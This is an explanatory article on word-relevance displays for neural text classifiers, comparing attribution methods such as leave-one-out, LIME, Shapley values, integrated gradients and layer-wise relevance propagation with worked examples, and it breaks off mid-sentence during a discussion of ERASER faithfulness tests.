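# Word-relevance displays for judging a neural text classifier's predictions

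## What word-relevance displays show and who uses them

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. It might label a film review as positive or negative, a forum post by topic, or a hospital incident report as a medication error. Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute a label through millions of small arithmetic steps, and nobody can tell from those steps why a text received its label. A word-relevance display is meant to show the reason by colouring the words of the text, or ranking them in a list beside it, according to how much each one contributed to the classifier's output. Researchers also call such a display a heatmap or a highlight explanation, and they call any method that produces the numbers used to colour or rank the words a feature attribution method.

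People use these displays to decide whether to act on a label or whether to keep using the classifier that produced it. The colours help only if they reflect what the classifier did and people read them correctly, and neither is guaranteed.

### From text to label

A neural network works on numbers, so the software first cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each token with an integer from a fixed list. Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline*, a page in the software company's online course on language models, shows how a small sentiment classifier processes two sentences. "I hate this so much!" becomes eight integers, six for the words and the exclamation mark and two for markers added at the start and end. The name "HuggingFace" in the other sentence becomes two tokens, so a display that colours whole words has to combine their scores.

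The network then looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. Layer after layer revises these vectors in the light of the other tokens in the sentence. A last component turns the result into one raw score per class, the logit. For "I hate this so much!" the logits are 4.17 for negative and −3.35 for positive. A logit can take any value and means little by itself, so a function called softmax converts the whole set into probabilities:

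$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. The two logits become probabilities of 0.9995 and 0.0005, and the program reports the more probable label, "negative".

A sentiment classifier labels the sentence "I've been waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life" positive with a probability of 0.96, although a person could easily write those words as a complaint. The output doesn't show which words raised the score. For one text and one class, a word-relevance display gives each word a signed number that shows how much it added to or subtracted from the score of that class. The numbers don't show whether the label is right, and they may not hold for the same words in another sentence. They also depend on which class the analyst asks about, which need not be the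 one the network picked.

### A post about motion sickness

A much-reproduced example comes from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups on twenty subjects. One post explains why astronauts get motion sickness and compares the feeling to a roller coaster ride. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, show this text coloured for the class "sci.med", the group on medicine. Their scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the logit of a class backwards through the network and divides it among the words. The medical words "sickness", "body" and "discomfort" support sci.med and appear in red. "Ride", "astronaut" and "Shuttle", which look like spaceflight words to someone scanning the text, count against it and appear in blue.

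Samek and colleagues say that the classifier correctly assigned this post to sci.med. But *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) had already printed what looks like the same post, listed as document 61393 of "sci.space" and correctly classified. That paper coloured the text for sci.med as well as for sci.space and "rec.motorcycles". The earlier account is probably right, since the document's name includes its group. If so, the red and blue words show the evidence for and against a class that the network did not predict. That is a good use of the method, but a reader who took the picture as the reason for the final label would have misread it.

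Samek and colleagues take "ride", along with "astronaut" and "Shuttle", as a sign of the space topic. But Arras and colleagues report that "ride" counted heavily against every class they tried except rec.motorcycles, so it counted against sci.space too. The network had apparently learned to connect riding with motorbikes. Misreading "ride" is easy because the method gives each word a number but no reason for it, and a reader who sees a blue "ride" a few words from a blue "Shuttle" may assume that both are about space.

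### Relevance to the label and activity inside the network

Samek and colleagues separate methods that explain individual predictions from methods for studying what a model has learned in general. The second kind can also produce coloured text, so the two are sometimes confused. For instance, the newsgroup classifier contains 800 small detectors that each respond to pairs of neighbouring words. A developer could learn something about the network by colouring the words that set off one of these detectors. But the last layer multiplies each detector's output by a separate weight for every class. If the weight for sci.med were close to zero, the coloured words would have almost no bearing on the sci.med score, however strongly the detector responded. A picture of the vectors at a middle layer has the same limitation.

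Attention maps are harder to tell apart from word-relevance displays because the two can look identical. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, uses attention to mix information between tokens. Each token draws on the others in proportions, called attention weights, that the network computes for each text. These weights are easy to extract and display over the words, and Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists them among the sources that researchers have used for token scores. But a large weight means only that one token drew heavily on another at one point in the network, and later layers may make little use of that information. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that researchers had treated attention as interpretable by design until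 several papers in 2019 cast doubt on it. They advise testing such claims in the same way as any other explanation. An attention map can therefore serve as a word-relevance display only where someone has shown that its weights track the classifier's output.

### Where the displays came from

The first word-relevance displays borrowed from image recognition, where researchers were already colouring the pixels that mattered to a network's answer. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) describes two forerunners for text, one that picked out important sentences and one that coloured words within a sentence. Both used gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes when the input changes slightly. Researchers had judged the word heatmaps only by eye, on example sentences. In June 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) demonstrated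 LIME, a system that removes words at random, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. It showed a bar chart of the most important words beside the text and highlighted the same words in the colour of the class they supported, a layout that many later tools share. An explanation usually took under three seconds. The first of the two papers by Arras and colleagues followed in August and applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which had been used on images, to text. The displays have outlasted the classifiers of that year. Sun notes that researchers have adapted the scoring methods to language models that generate text, even as much of the field has moved on to explanations written in sentences.

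### Two questions, and the people who ask them

Ribeiro and colleagues also distinguished between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave sensibly once it is in use.

The LIME paper's running example shows that a correct prediction can rest on irrelevant words. A classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94% of unseen posts right. It was a support vector machine, an older type of model, rather than a neural network. For one post, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the words behind the prediction. These look like remnants of message headers and have nothing to do with religion. They are a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sound reason for it. The prediction for that post could still be correct, but anyone planning to run the model on text without headers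 can see from the list that it may get fewer than 94% right.

A hospital example from 2024 has the same structure. *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification* applied LIME to a classifier of patient safety reports, a support vector machine that used the output of a neural language model. The classifier labeled one report as medication because of "ketorolac", "ibuprofen" and "doses", which is reasonable for a report about wrong doses. It correctly labeled another as equipment, but because of "our", "handle" and "or". Someone who only has to route the second report can safely accept the label, but the words behind it should worry the person responsible for the system.

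One display can raise the suspicion that a classifier relies on the wrong words, but it can't settle the question, since the classifier might use good words in the next fifty reports. The hospital researchers therefore also collected the most common influential words across the whole data set, and found "was", "not" and "till" among them. Ribeiro and colleagues use a procedure that selects which displays to show, based on how many explanations a person is willing to read. It picks texts that together cover as many of the important words as possible, with little repetition.

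Displays can also give people a reason to choose between two models with nearly the same accuracy. Arras and colleagues compared the newsgroup network, which was right on 80.19% of test posts, with a support vector machine that was right on 80.10%. Both classified the motion-sickness post correctly. For sci.med, though, the support vector machine gave large scores to "the", "is" and "of", and it counted "sickness" and "distress" as evidence against medicine. Its strongest words for sci.space included "henry", "pat" and "nicho", which occurs in only nine training posts, all of them in the space group.

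Which question matters more depends on the job. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and sorted the people around a model into builders, breakers (who probe it for faults) and consumers (who use its output). Builders and breakers mostly need to know whether the model is fit for use. Model developers are in this group, and they can look at many texts and change the model if they dislike what they find. A content moderator working through a queue of posts is a consumer, who typically has one post, one label, little time and no power to retrain the model.

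Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, studied a network that sorts medical literature by predicting whether a clinical study is methodologically rigorous. Two established scoring methods picked out words such as "randomized" and "blind", which a specialist would hope to see. The 200 studies in the sample came to 80,901 tokens, about 400 each, so readers need some kind of colouring or ranking to make sense of the scores. The comparison was purely computational and did not test whether the highlighted words would help a clinician.

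Word highlighting can't give fact-checkers all the explanation they want. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents about the explanations they need from automated tools. The interviewees asked for the model's path from evidence to verdict, references to specific evidence, and a clear indication of what is uncertain or missing. Highlighting might partly meet the second request, but it can't show the model's path or mark a document that the system never found. Warren and colleagues add that studies of explainable fact-checking have almost always recruited laypeople from a few Western countries, so there is little evidence about professionals.

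### Faithful, plausible, useful

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed. The support vector machine from the newsgroup comparison is a clear example. Its score for a class is a sum of one term per word plus a constant, so a display of those terms is necessarily faithful. That display shows "sickness" counting against the medicine class. When a model uses words in unreasonable ways, a faithful explanation will look unreasonable too, and the analyst needs to see that.

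Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks reasonable to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A display that marks "sickness" in red for sci.med is plausible to anyone who knows what the word means, and it would be just as plausible if the network had ignored the word. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and believes the explanation describes how the model reached it.

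A person relies appropriately on a model if they accept its output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The patient safety study included a third report, about equipment, which the classifier wrongly filed under medication because of the words "pitocin" (a drug), "pump", "available" and "use". A reviewer who accepts the medication label on the ibuprofen report but rejects it on this one is relying on the classifier appropriately, while one who accepts both is over-relying on it. The display might help the reviewer notice the error, since "pump" is a strange reason to choose the medication label, but it might also make the label more convincing, since "pitocin" seems like a very good reason.

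A display can improve people's decisions without faithfully showing which words the classifier relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical heatmap that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust labels that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting would be false in every case.

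## Choosing the output to explain and scoring each word

Colouring a word by its relevance requires first choosing which of the classifier's numbers to explain. This could be the logit of one class, the probability of that class, or the difference between the logits of two classes. The choice matters because a word that looks decisive for one of these numbers can look irrelevant for another.

### Logit, probability or difference

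With two classes, the probability of the first depends only on how far its logit leads the other:

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}}$$

This curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Suppose deleting a word shrinks the lead by 1 logit. If the lead was 5, the probability falls from 0.993 to 0.982. If the lead was 1, it falls from 0.731 to 0.5. A display based on probability would leave the word nearly uncoloured in the first text and colour it strongly in the second, although deleting it shrinks the lead equally in both.

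When a prediction is confident, its probability changes little even if the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, change a lot. (With two classes, the log-odds equal the predicted class's logit minus the other class's.) The language models studied in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, often give their top answer a probability above 0.95. If a prediction rests on two redundant cues, removing one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which introduced the DeepLIFT scoring method, prefers logits for a similar reason. The SHAP software's documentation, in *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, adds that word scores should sum to the output,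 and that probabilities are not additive.

Probability is still the natural choice for someone who wants to know how much deleting a word would change the displayed probability. Another page of the documentation, *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, explains that the features that matter for reaching 99.9% may differ from those that matter for reaching 60%, so changing the scale can change the ranking. When Delaunay compared probability and log-odds on ordinary text, neither gave consistently better scores.

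A single logit has a different weakness. If a word raises every class's logit by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, but the word still gets a high score for whichever class the analyst asks about. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) adds that two networks can agree on every probability near an input and still have very different single-logit explanations. Subtracting one logit from another removes the shared part. In the motion-sickness post, "ride" counted heavily against every class except the motorcycle group. An analyst who explained the sci.med logit minus the sci.space logit would probably have seen much of that effect cancel, and would have been less tempted to read "ride" as a spaceflight word.

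The difference between two classes' logits is also easy to compute. In most classifiers, the last layer gets each logit by multiplying the text's final vector by a row of weights for that class. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) subtracts one row from the other to get the single direction along which the two classes differ. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) explains the same difference with concepts instead of words. However, someone has to choose the rival class. With twenty newsgroups there are nineteen candidates, and a word can favour sci.med over one but not another. The softmax probability compares a class with all its rivals at once, and *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) supports explaining it for that reason, based on experiments with images. The log-odds of one class against all the rest are a reasonable compromise.

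### Two words, four texts

The scoring methods are easiest to compare on a classifier small enough to work through by hand. Let $n$ be 1 if a text contains "not" and 0 otherwise, let $g$ do the same for "good", and let $f$ be the lead of the positive logit over the negative one:

$$f = 2g - 0.5n - 3ng$$

| Text | $f$ | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0.50 |
| not | −0.5 | 0.38 |
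| good | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| not good | −1.5 | 0.18 |

"Good" is favourable by itself, and "not" is slightly unfavourable. Having both words lowers the score by another 3 logits, so the classifier correctly labels "not good" negative. How much of the total score of −1.5 belongs to each word?

### Scoring words by deleting them

Leave-one-out is the simplest method. It runs the classifier on the full text, deletes one word, runs it again and takes the difference:

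$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Deleting "not" raises the score from −1.5 to 2, so "not" gets −3.5. Deleting "good" raises it to −0.5, so "good" gets −1.0. Each word's reference input is the text without that word. Scoring a text of $M$ words takes $M+1$ runs of the classifier, and the analyst needs only its output. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) used this kind of deletion on words, phrases, and parts of the network's internal vectors.

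To delete a word, Delaunay removed it and closed the gap, which keeps the text fairly natural. Replacing the word with a placeholder preserves the positions of the other words, but many language models were never trained on such a placeholder, so it may cause part of the measured effect.

Leave-one-out also misses the importance of redundant words. If a review contains both "superb" and "magnificent", and either would be enough for a positive label, deleting just one changes little, so both may score close to zero. The software has to delete them together to reveal their effect.

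LIME does this, since it deletes words in random sets, and the simple model it fits to the outputs is additive. If $z_i$ is 1 when word $i$ is still present and 0 when it is gone, the fit looks for the scores $\phi_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big)^2$$

The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for altered texts that are closer to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words in the explanation by first selecting the most useful words and then fitting scores only for those. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, but it needs many of them. ELI5's *TextExplainer*, a free implementation for text, generates 5,000 altered texts by default. These altered texts together serve as the reference, so there is no single reference input.

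For "not good", suppose all four texts are in the sample and the cap is off. If the weighting is wide enough to count the four texts equally, LIME gives −2.0 to "not" and +0.5 to "good". If it is so narrow that the empty text hardly counts, the scores are −3.5 and −1.0. So the width setting alone can determine whether "good" appears as evidence for or against a positive label.

ELI5 also checks how often the additive model agrees with the classifier on further altered texts. Agreement was 0.99 for a post about kidney stones. It fell to 0.79 for an artificial classifier that looked partly at whether the document's length was odd or even, which was a useful warning of a bad fit. But the check can miss a bad fit. Agreement was still 0.92 for a third classifier that worked on fragments of four or five characters, although the explanation treated whole words as the units. The check missed this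 because deleting whole words never produced the texts that would have shown the mistake.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. The idea is to start from an empty text, add the words one at a time, and note how much the score changes when word $i$ arrives. The result depends on which words are already there, so the method averages over every possible order:

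$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all words and $S$ is the set already present. Adding "not" changes the text's score by −0.5 if it is added first and by −3.5 if it is added second, which averages to −2.0. Adding "good" changes it by +2.0 if it is added first and by −1.0 if it is added second, which averages to +0.5. These averages are the two words' scores, and they add up to −1.5, the difference between the score of "not good" and that of the empty text.

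Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among methods that give every feature one additive score, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores plus a baseline must equal the model's output, absent features must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee all three. With equal weights, for example, LIME's scores for the two words in "not good" match the Shapley values, but its fitted model predicts −0.75 for the phrase instead of −1.5.

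Exact Shapley values need up to $2^M$ runs, which is already more than a million for a twenty-word sentence. Lundberg and Lee found a way round this called KernelSHAP. It fits the same kind of additive model as LIME but uses the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of words still present. With every altered text included, this fit returns the Shapley values exactly, and with a sample it approximates them. Delaunay used at most 512 altered texts per input, which is exact for up to nine words, and took the empty text as the reference input. Lundberg and Lee's own definition fills in absent features with what the data would lead one to expect, which is harder to do for words.

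### Scoring words from inside the network

Anyone who has the network's weights can avoid most of these runs. Software can compute the gradient (the steepness of the score) for every number in the input in one backward pass through the network, however long the text is. Gradient times input multiplies each number in a token's vector by its gradient and adds up the products:

$$\phi_i = \sum_d x_{i,d}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,d}}$$

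Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain multiplying the gradient by the input with an example of two investments. One returns 1.05 times the stake and the other returns 10 times. These multiples are the gradients, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions to the total, rather than the effect of the next dollar. It also implicitly uses zero as the reference input.

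In the two-word classifier, $n$ and $g$ can stand in for the token vectors. The gradient for "not" is $-0.5-3g$, which is $-3.5$ when "good" is present. The gradient for "good" is $2-3n$, which is $-1.0$ when "not" is present. These match the leave-one-out scores because $f$ is linear in each word when the other is held fixed. Real networks are not linear in each input, so the gradient can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-input example whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit even though the output depends entirely on it.

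Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues set the reference vectors to zero. No real text has all-zero vectors, but they argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so zero can reasonably represent the absence of information. The software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. The scores should add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and the reference, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding points until they roughly do. This check can fail in newer networks. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found large gaps between the two totals in a mixture-of-experts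 model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks changed along the line from the reference to the text, and the gap shrank considerably when Nguyen held that choice fixed.

Along the line for "not good", both $n$ and $g$ equal $\alpha$. The gradient for "not" is $-0.5-3\alpha$, which averages to −2.0, and the gradient for "good" is $2-3\alpha$, which averages to +0.5. These averages equal the Shapley values, but the two methods don't always agree. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients from zero give all the credit to the 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result "somewhat subjective", though they argued that integrated gradients were the only method with certain desirable properties. Others later found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn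 (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave new sets of assumptions under which the method is unique.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the coloured motion-sickness post, needs a rule for dividing the score at each layer. Samek and colleagues give the basic one as

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'k} + \epsilon}\,R_k$$

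$R_k$ is the share that unit $k$ in the upper layer has received, $x_j$ is the activity of unit $j$ in the layer below, and $w_{jk}$ is the strength of their connection. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, the shares in each layer add up to the original score. The method takes one forward and one backward pass, but it needs the weights, the activity of every layer, and a suitable rule for each type of layer. It has no explicit reference input, though Lundberg and Lee treat it as a comparison with a network in which every unit has zero activity.

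To apply the rule to "not good", suppose the network has a hidden unit that computes $n+g-1$ and outputs zero if the result is negative, so that it is active only when both words are present. The output is the sum of $2g$, $-0.5n$ and −3 times this unit, which gives the right score for all four texts. The rule above splits the −3 equally between the two words, for totals of −2.0 for "not" and +0.5 for "good". The version that Ancona and colleagues analyse includes the constant −1 in the denominator, which reduces it from 2 to 1. Each word then gets the full −3 and the constant gets +3, so the totals are −3.5 for "not" and −1.0 for "good". If a paper reports "LRP scores" without stating the rule, readers can't tell which version it used. Sundararajan and colleagues also built two networks that had the same output for every input and got different relevance scores from them.

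| Method | Access | Cost for $M$ words | Reference input | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Outputs | $M+1$ runs | The text without the word | −3.5 | −1.0 |
| LIME | Outputs | Often thousands of runs | A cloud of altered texts | −3.5 to −2.0 | −1.0 to +0.5 |
| Shapley values | Outputs | Up to $2^M$ runs, fewer with sampling | Empty text or average input | −2.0 | +0.5 |
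| Gradient times input | Weights | One forward and one backward pass | Zero vectors, implicitly | −3.5 | −1.0 |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | About 20 to 300 gradient computations | Usually zero vectors | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Weights and activity of each layer | One forward and one backward pass | None explicit | −3.5 or −2.0 | −1.0 or +0.5 |

### Why "good" changes colour

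With the usual colours, "good" is blue under leave-one-out and red under Shapley values for the same text and classifier. Both calculations are correct, but they differ in how they assign the −3 that appears only when both words are present.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* that fourteen scoring methods, including most of those above, are weighted sums of the effects of individual words, here +2 for "good" and −0.5 for "not", and the extra effect of words in combination, here −3. Leave-one-out counts the −3 twice by giving all of it to each word, while Shapley values give half to each. If a method gives "good" a fraction $w$ of the combination's effect, the word's score is $2-3w$, and its colour flips once $w$ exceeds two thirds.

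Deng and colleagues hold that a method should allocate each combined effect exactly once, which counts against leave-one-out. That seems right for someone who wants the scores to add up to the output. But −1.0 is exactly the effect of deleting "good" from "not good", and someone who plans to edit the text will care more about that than about the sum. Experiments are needed to determine whether a method's scores predict a real network's behaviour.

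No other way of dividing the score between the two words would fix this. To predict every deletion correctly, "not" would have to score −3.5 and "good" −1.0, and the two scores would have to add up to −1.5, but they add up to −4.5. The classifier above has three coefficients, while a display with one number per word has only two numbers for this phrase. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for the methods they studied, the scores add up correctly for every set of deleted words only if the model behaves linearly.

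How much the choice of scoring method matters depends on the network. On film reviews, Ancona and colleagues found that all the methods they tested agreed for a very shallow network, which in effect added up the words without regard to context. The methods disagreed for a recurrent network, which reads the words in order and can combine them.

### Scores for pairs of words and spans

The obvious response is to give the combination its own number. For two words, one can subtract the separate effects from the joint one:

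$$f(\text{not good}) - f(\text{not}) - f(\text{good}) + f(\text{empty}) = -1.5 + 0.5 - 2 + 0 = -3$$

A token-pair explanation scores every pair of tokens and produces a grid. A 400-token abstract has 79,800 pairs, far too many to draw, and the grid still leaves out combinations of three or more tokens. Fitting scores only for neighbouring words requires fewer scores. The default model in ELI5 has a separate weight for each adjacent pair, so it can represent "not good" directly, but it can't link a "not" to a "good" five words away.

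Sun illustrates the options with a fact-checking example, in which a network compares a claim with a piece of evidence. Single-token scores might highlight "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but they don't show which word in the claim goes with which word in the evidence. Token-pair scores show these links, such as the one between "USA" and "California", but a list of isolated pairs is hard to read. Span-pair explanations link whole phrases, such as "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County". One way to find these spans is to treat the token-pair scores as link strengths in a graph and use a clustering algorithm to group strongly linked tokens.

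The choice of output also matters when scoring combinations of words, because the probability scale can make words appear to interact when their effects on the logit simply add. Suppose the probability starts at 0.5 and two favourable words each add 3 logits, with no interaction. The first word raises the probability to 0.953 and the second raises it only to 0.998, so the words look redundant on the probability scale. Using planted rules whose right answer was known, Delaunay found that log-odds recovered redundant cues more reliably in confident predictions, but did worse than probabilities on cues that matter only in combination. "Not good" is one such combination, so an analyst mainly concerned with negation has some reason to compute pair scores on both scales.

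### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights also come as a grid of token pairs, and they take almost no extra computation because the network already produces them. But they are never negative and don't refer to any class. An attention map of "not good" might give both words large weights without showing that one of them pushes the label towards negative.

The deeper objection is that attention is not the only route information takes through the network. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that in recurrent networks with attention, a word can also reach the output through the network's running memory. In 2019 Jain and Wallace reported that they could often replace a trained network's attention weights with very different ones and hardly change its output. If two attention maps fit a prediction equally well, it is hard to call either the reason for it. Wiegreffe and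 Pinter replied the same year that the replacement weights were artificial, because the network had learned its attention together with everything else. They argued that a fair test would train a whole network that attends differently and predicts the same. They also questioned whether an explanation has to be the only possible one.

Much of this depends on what people want from the map. Someone who only wants a plausible account may be satisfied with one of several, but a display that claims to show how much each word contributed needs more than plausibility. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the attention weights as inputs and learns from deletion experiments how much each part of the attention mechanism should count. The scores are then based on evidence from the deletions, and computing them afterwards from attention takes little computation.

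### Explainers trained to mask text

*What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the "explainer", to do the highlighting. The explainer takes an input and gives every token a value between 0 and 1. The software multiplies each token's vector by its value, which shrinks the vector without changing its direction, and feeds the result to the frozen classifier. Training rewards the explainer when the classifier still gets the right answer from the masked input and becomes maximally uncertain when it is given only the rest. Further training terms keep the amount of visible text within limits and favour unbroken stretches over scattered tokens.

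Training the explainer took 38 rounds of about 20 minutes each on one high-end graphics processor. After that, each explanation needs only a single pass through the explainer. The method requires access to the classifier's internals. Its reference input is a fully masked sequence, for which the classifier should give roughly equal probabilities. The classifier didn't do so until the mask was also applied at a second point in the network.

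Berman and colleagues tested the method on DNA sequences rather than ordinary text. The classifier named the broadest biological group correctly 99.05% of the time on full sequences, 98.39% on masked ones and 46.70% with the mask inverted. When they rounded each mask value to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to 76.42%. The faint parts of the mask evidently still carried information, so a display that showed such a mask only as highlighted or unhighlighted text would leave out something the classifier used.

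### When the model returns only text

Many people now classify text by asking a language model on a company's servers for a label. They can't use gradients, relevance propagation or attention to score words there, and which other methods they can use depends on what the interface returns.

Some interfaces return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These are enough for leave-one-out, LIME or KernelSHAP if both labels are among those tokens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) explains that subtracting the log-probability of "negative" from that of "positive" gives the exact difference between their logits, because the softmax's normalising constant is the same for every token and cancels. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and Lusch, 2026) also derives token scores from next-token log-probabilities alone, using Bayes' rule.

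If the interface returns only the label, the analyst can still delete words and see whether the label changes, but this is a crude measure. In the two-word classifier, deleting "not" flips the label and deleting "good" does not, so "good" appears to have no effect. The analyst can estimate the probabilities by repeating each request and counting the answers, as long as the interface draws its answers in proportion to those probabilities, but this takes many requests. Telling 0.731 from 0.5 with reasonable confidence requires about 35 answers for each version of the text. Telling 0.993 from 0.982 requires nearly 800, and a 400-word text has 401 versions.

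TokenSHAP, which Delaunay describes, applies Shapley sampling to generated text and measures how similar the model's answer to an altered input is to its original answer. This works without probabilities, but the scores describe changes in the whole answer, including its wording. If the answer contains a label and a paragraph of justification, the label could flip while the whole answer is still scored as similar.

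Models that write out reasoning before the label raise a further problem, because each word they write becomes input for the next. In tests on 120 questions, Nguyen found that a model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution for the next word and the question received 25%. The question also shaped those earlier words, so its lower share doesn't mean it had little influence. An analyst has to decide whether to hold the written reasoning fixed or let the model rewrite it after each deletion, and should tell the reader which.

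An open model can stand in for the closed one, which makes all the methods above available. The scores describe the stand-in, and they apply to the closed model only to the extent that the two respond alike when words change. At a minimum, one should compare their log-odds on a sample of edited texts, where the interface allows it. Asking the closed model which words mattered is even easier, but its answer is also generated text, which may be plausible without being faithful.

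Some tools score words without running the model. *VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to visualise how language models prioritise the words of a prompt. It deletes each word and measures the change in a sum of GloVe vectors, which come from a fixed table of word meanings outside the model. In "The AI system processes natural language effectively", "AI" scores highest, at 10.60. Because the calculation uses only the GloVe table, this score would be the same for any model and any label.

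For a classification task, changing models may be simplest. The decision models in Delaunay's audit return a probability for every permitted answer in one pass, and several run on the user's own computer, which makes it practical to test hundreds of deletions per text. Delaunay sent each question in a separate request because some models gave different answers when they received several questions together.

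## Testing whether the scores describe the model

The word "good" came out blue under one scoring method and red under another, and neither calculation contained a mistake. To find out which scores describe a real network, an analyst has to experiment on it by changing the text, the weights or the training data and seeing whether the scores respond as they should. These are the checks to run before anyone relies on a display:

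| Check | What to do | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the top words | Remove the highest-scoring words and rerun the classifier | The probability hardly moves |
| Keep only the top words | Remove everything else | The probability collapses |
| Compare with random words | Repeat both steps with equally many random words | Random words do about as well |
| Change the seed or the method | Retrain from another random start, or score the text a second way | The top words change |
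| Randomise the weights | Scramble what the network learned and score again | The colours stay the same |
| Plant a shortcut | Train a copy of the model to rely on a known word | That word ranks low |

### A deletion test by hand

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.92 probability of being positive, and the display highlights two words. Without those words the probability is 0.40, and with only those words it is 0.85. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, turned these comparisons into two measures:

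$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x\setminus r) = 0.92 - 0.40 = 0.52$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r) = 0.92 - 0.85 = 0.07$$

Here $x$ is the whole text, $r$ is the set of highlighted words, and $p$ is the probability of the class the model originally predicted. Comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency should be low. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score means the highlighted words were nearly enough.

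Deleting two random words instead lowers the probability by only 0.04, to 0.88. Deleting the highlighted words lowers it 13 times as much. In log-odds, the drops are 2.85 for the highlighted words and 0.45 for the random ones, a ratio of about six. The display passes the test on either scale, but one random draw is weak evidence, and DeYoung and colleagues averaged ten draws.

The sufficiency of 0.07 needs its own comparison, with two random words kept and everything else deleted. If those also gave 0.85, the 0.07 would not be evidence that the scores had found the important words. In ERASER, for example, random words had a sufficiency of −0.026 on articles about clinical trials, so the model was slightly more confident with random words than with the full article, though it was also a poor model for that task. A low comprehensiveness can mislead too, because a third word might carry the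 same evidence as the two deleted ones.

The result also depends on how many words count as "top". DeYoung and colleagues therefore averaged over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. On film reviews, with a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language network from 2018, they found:

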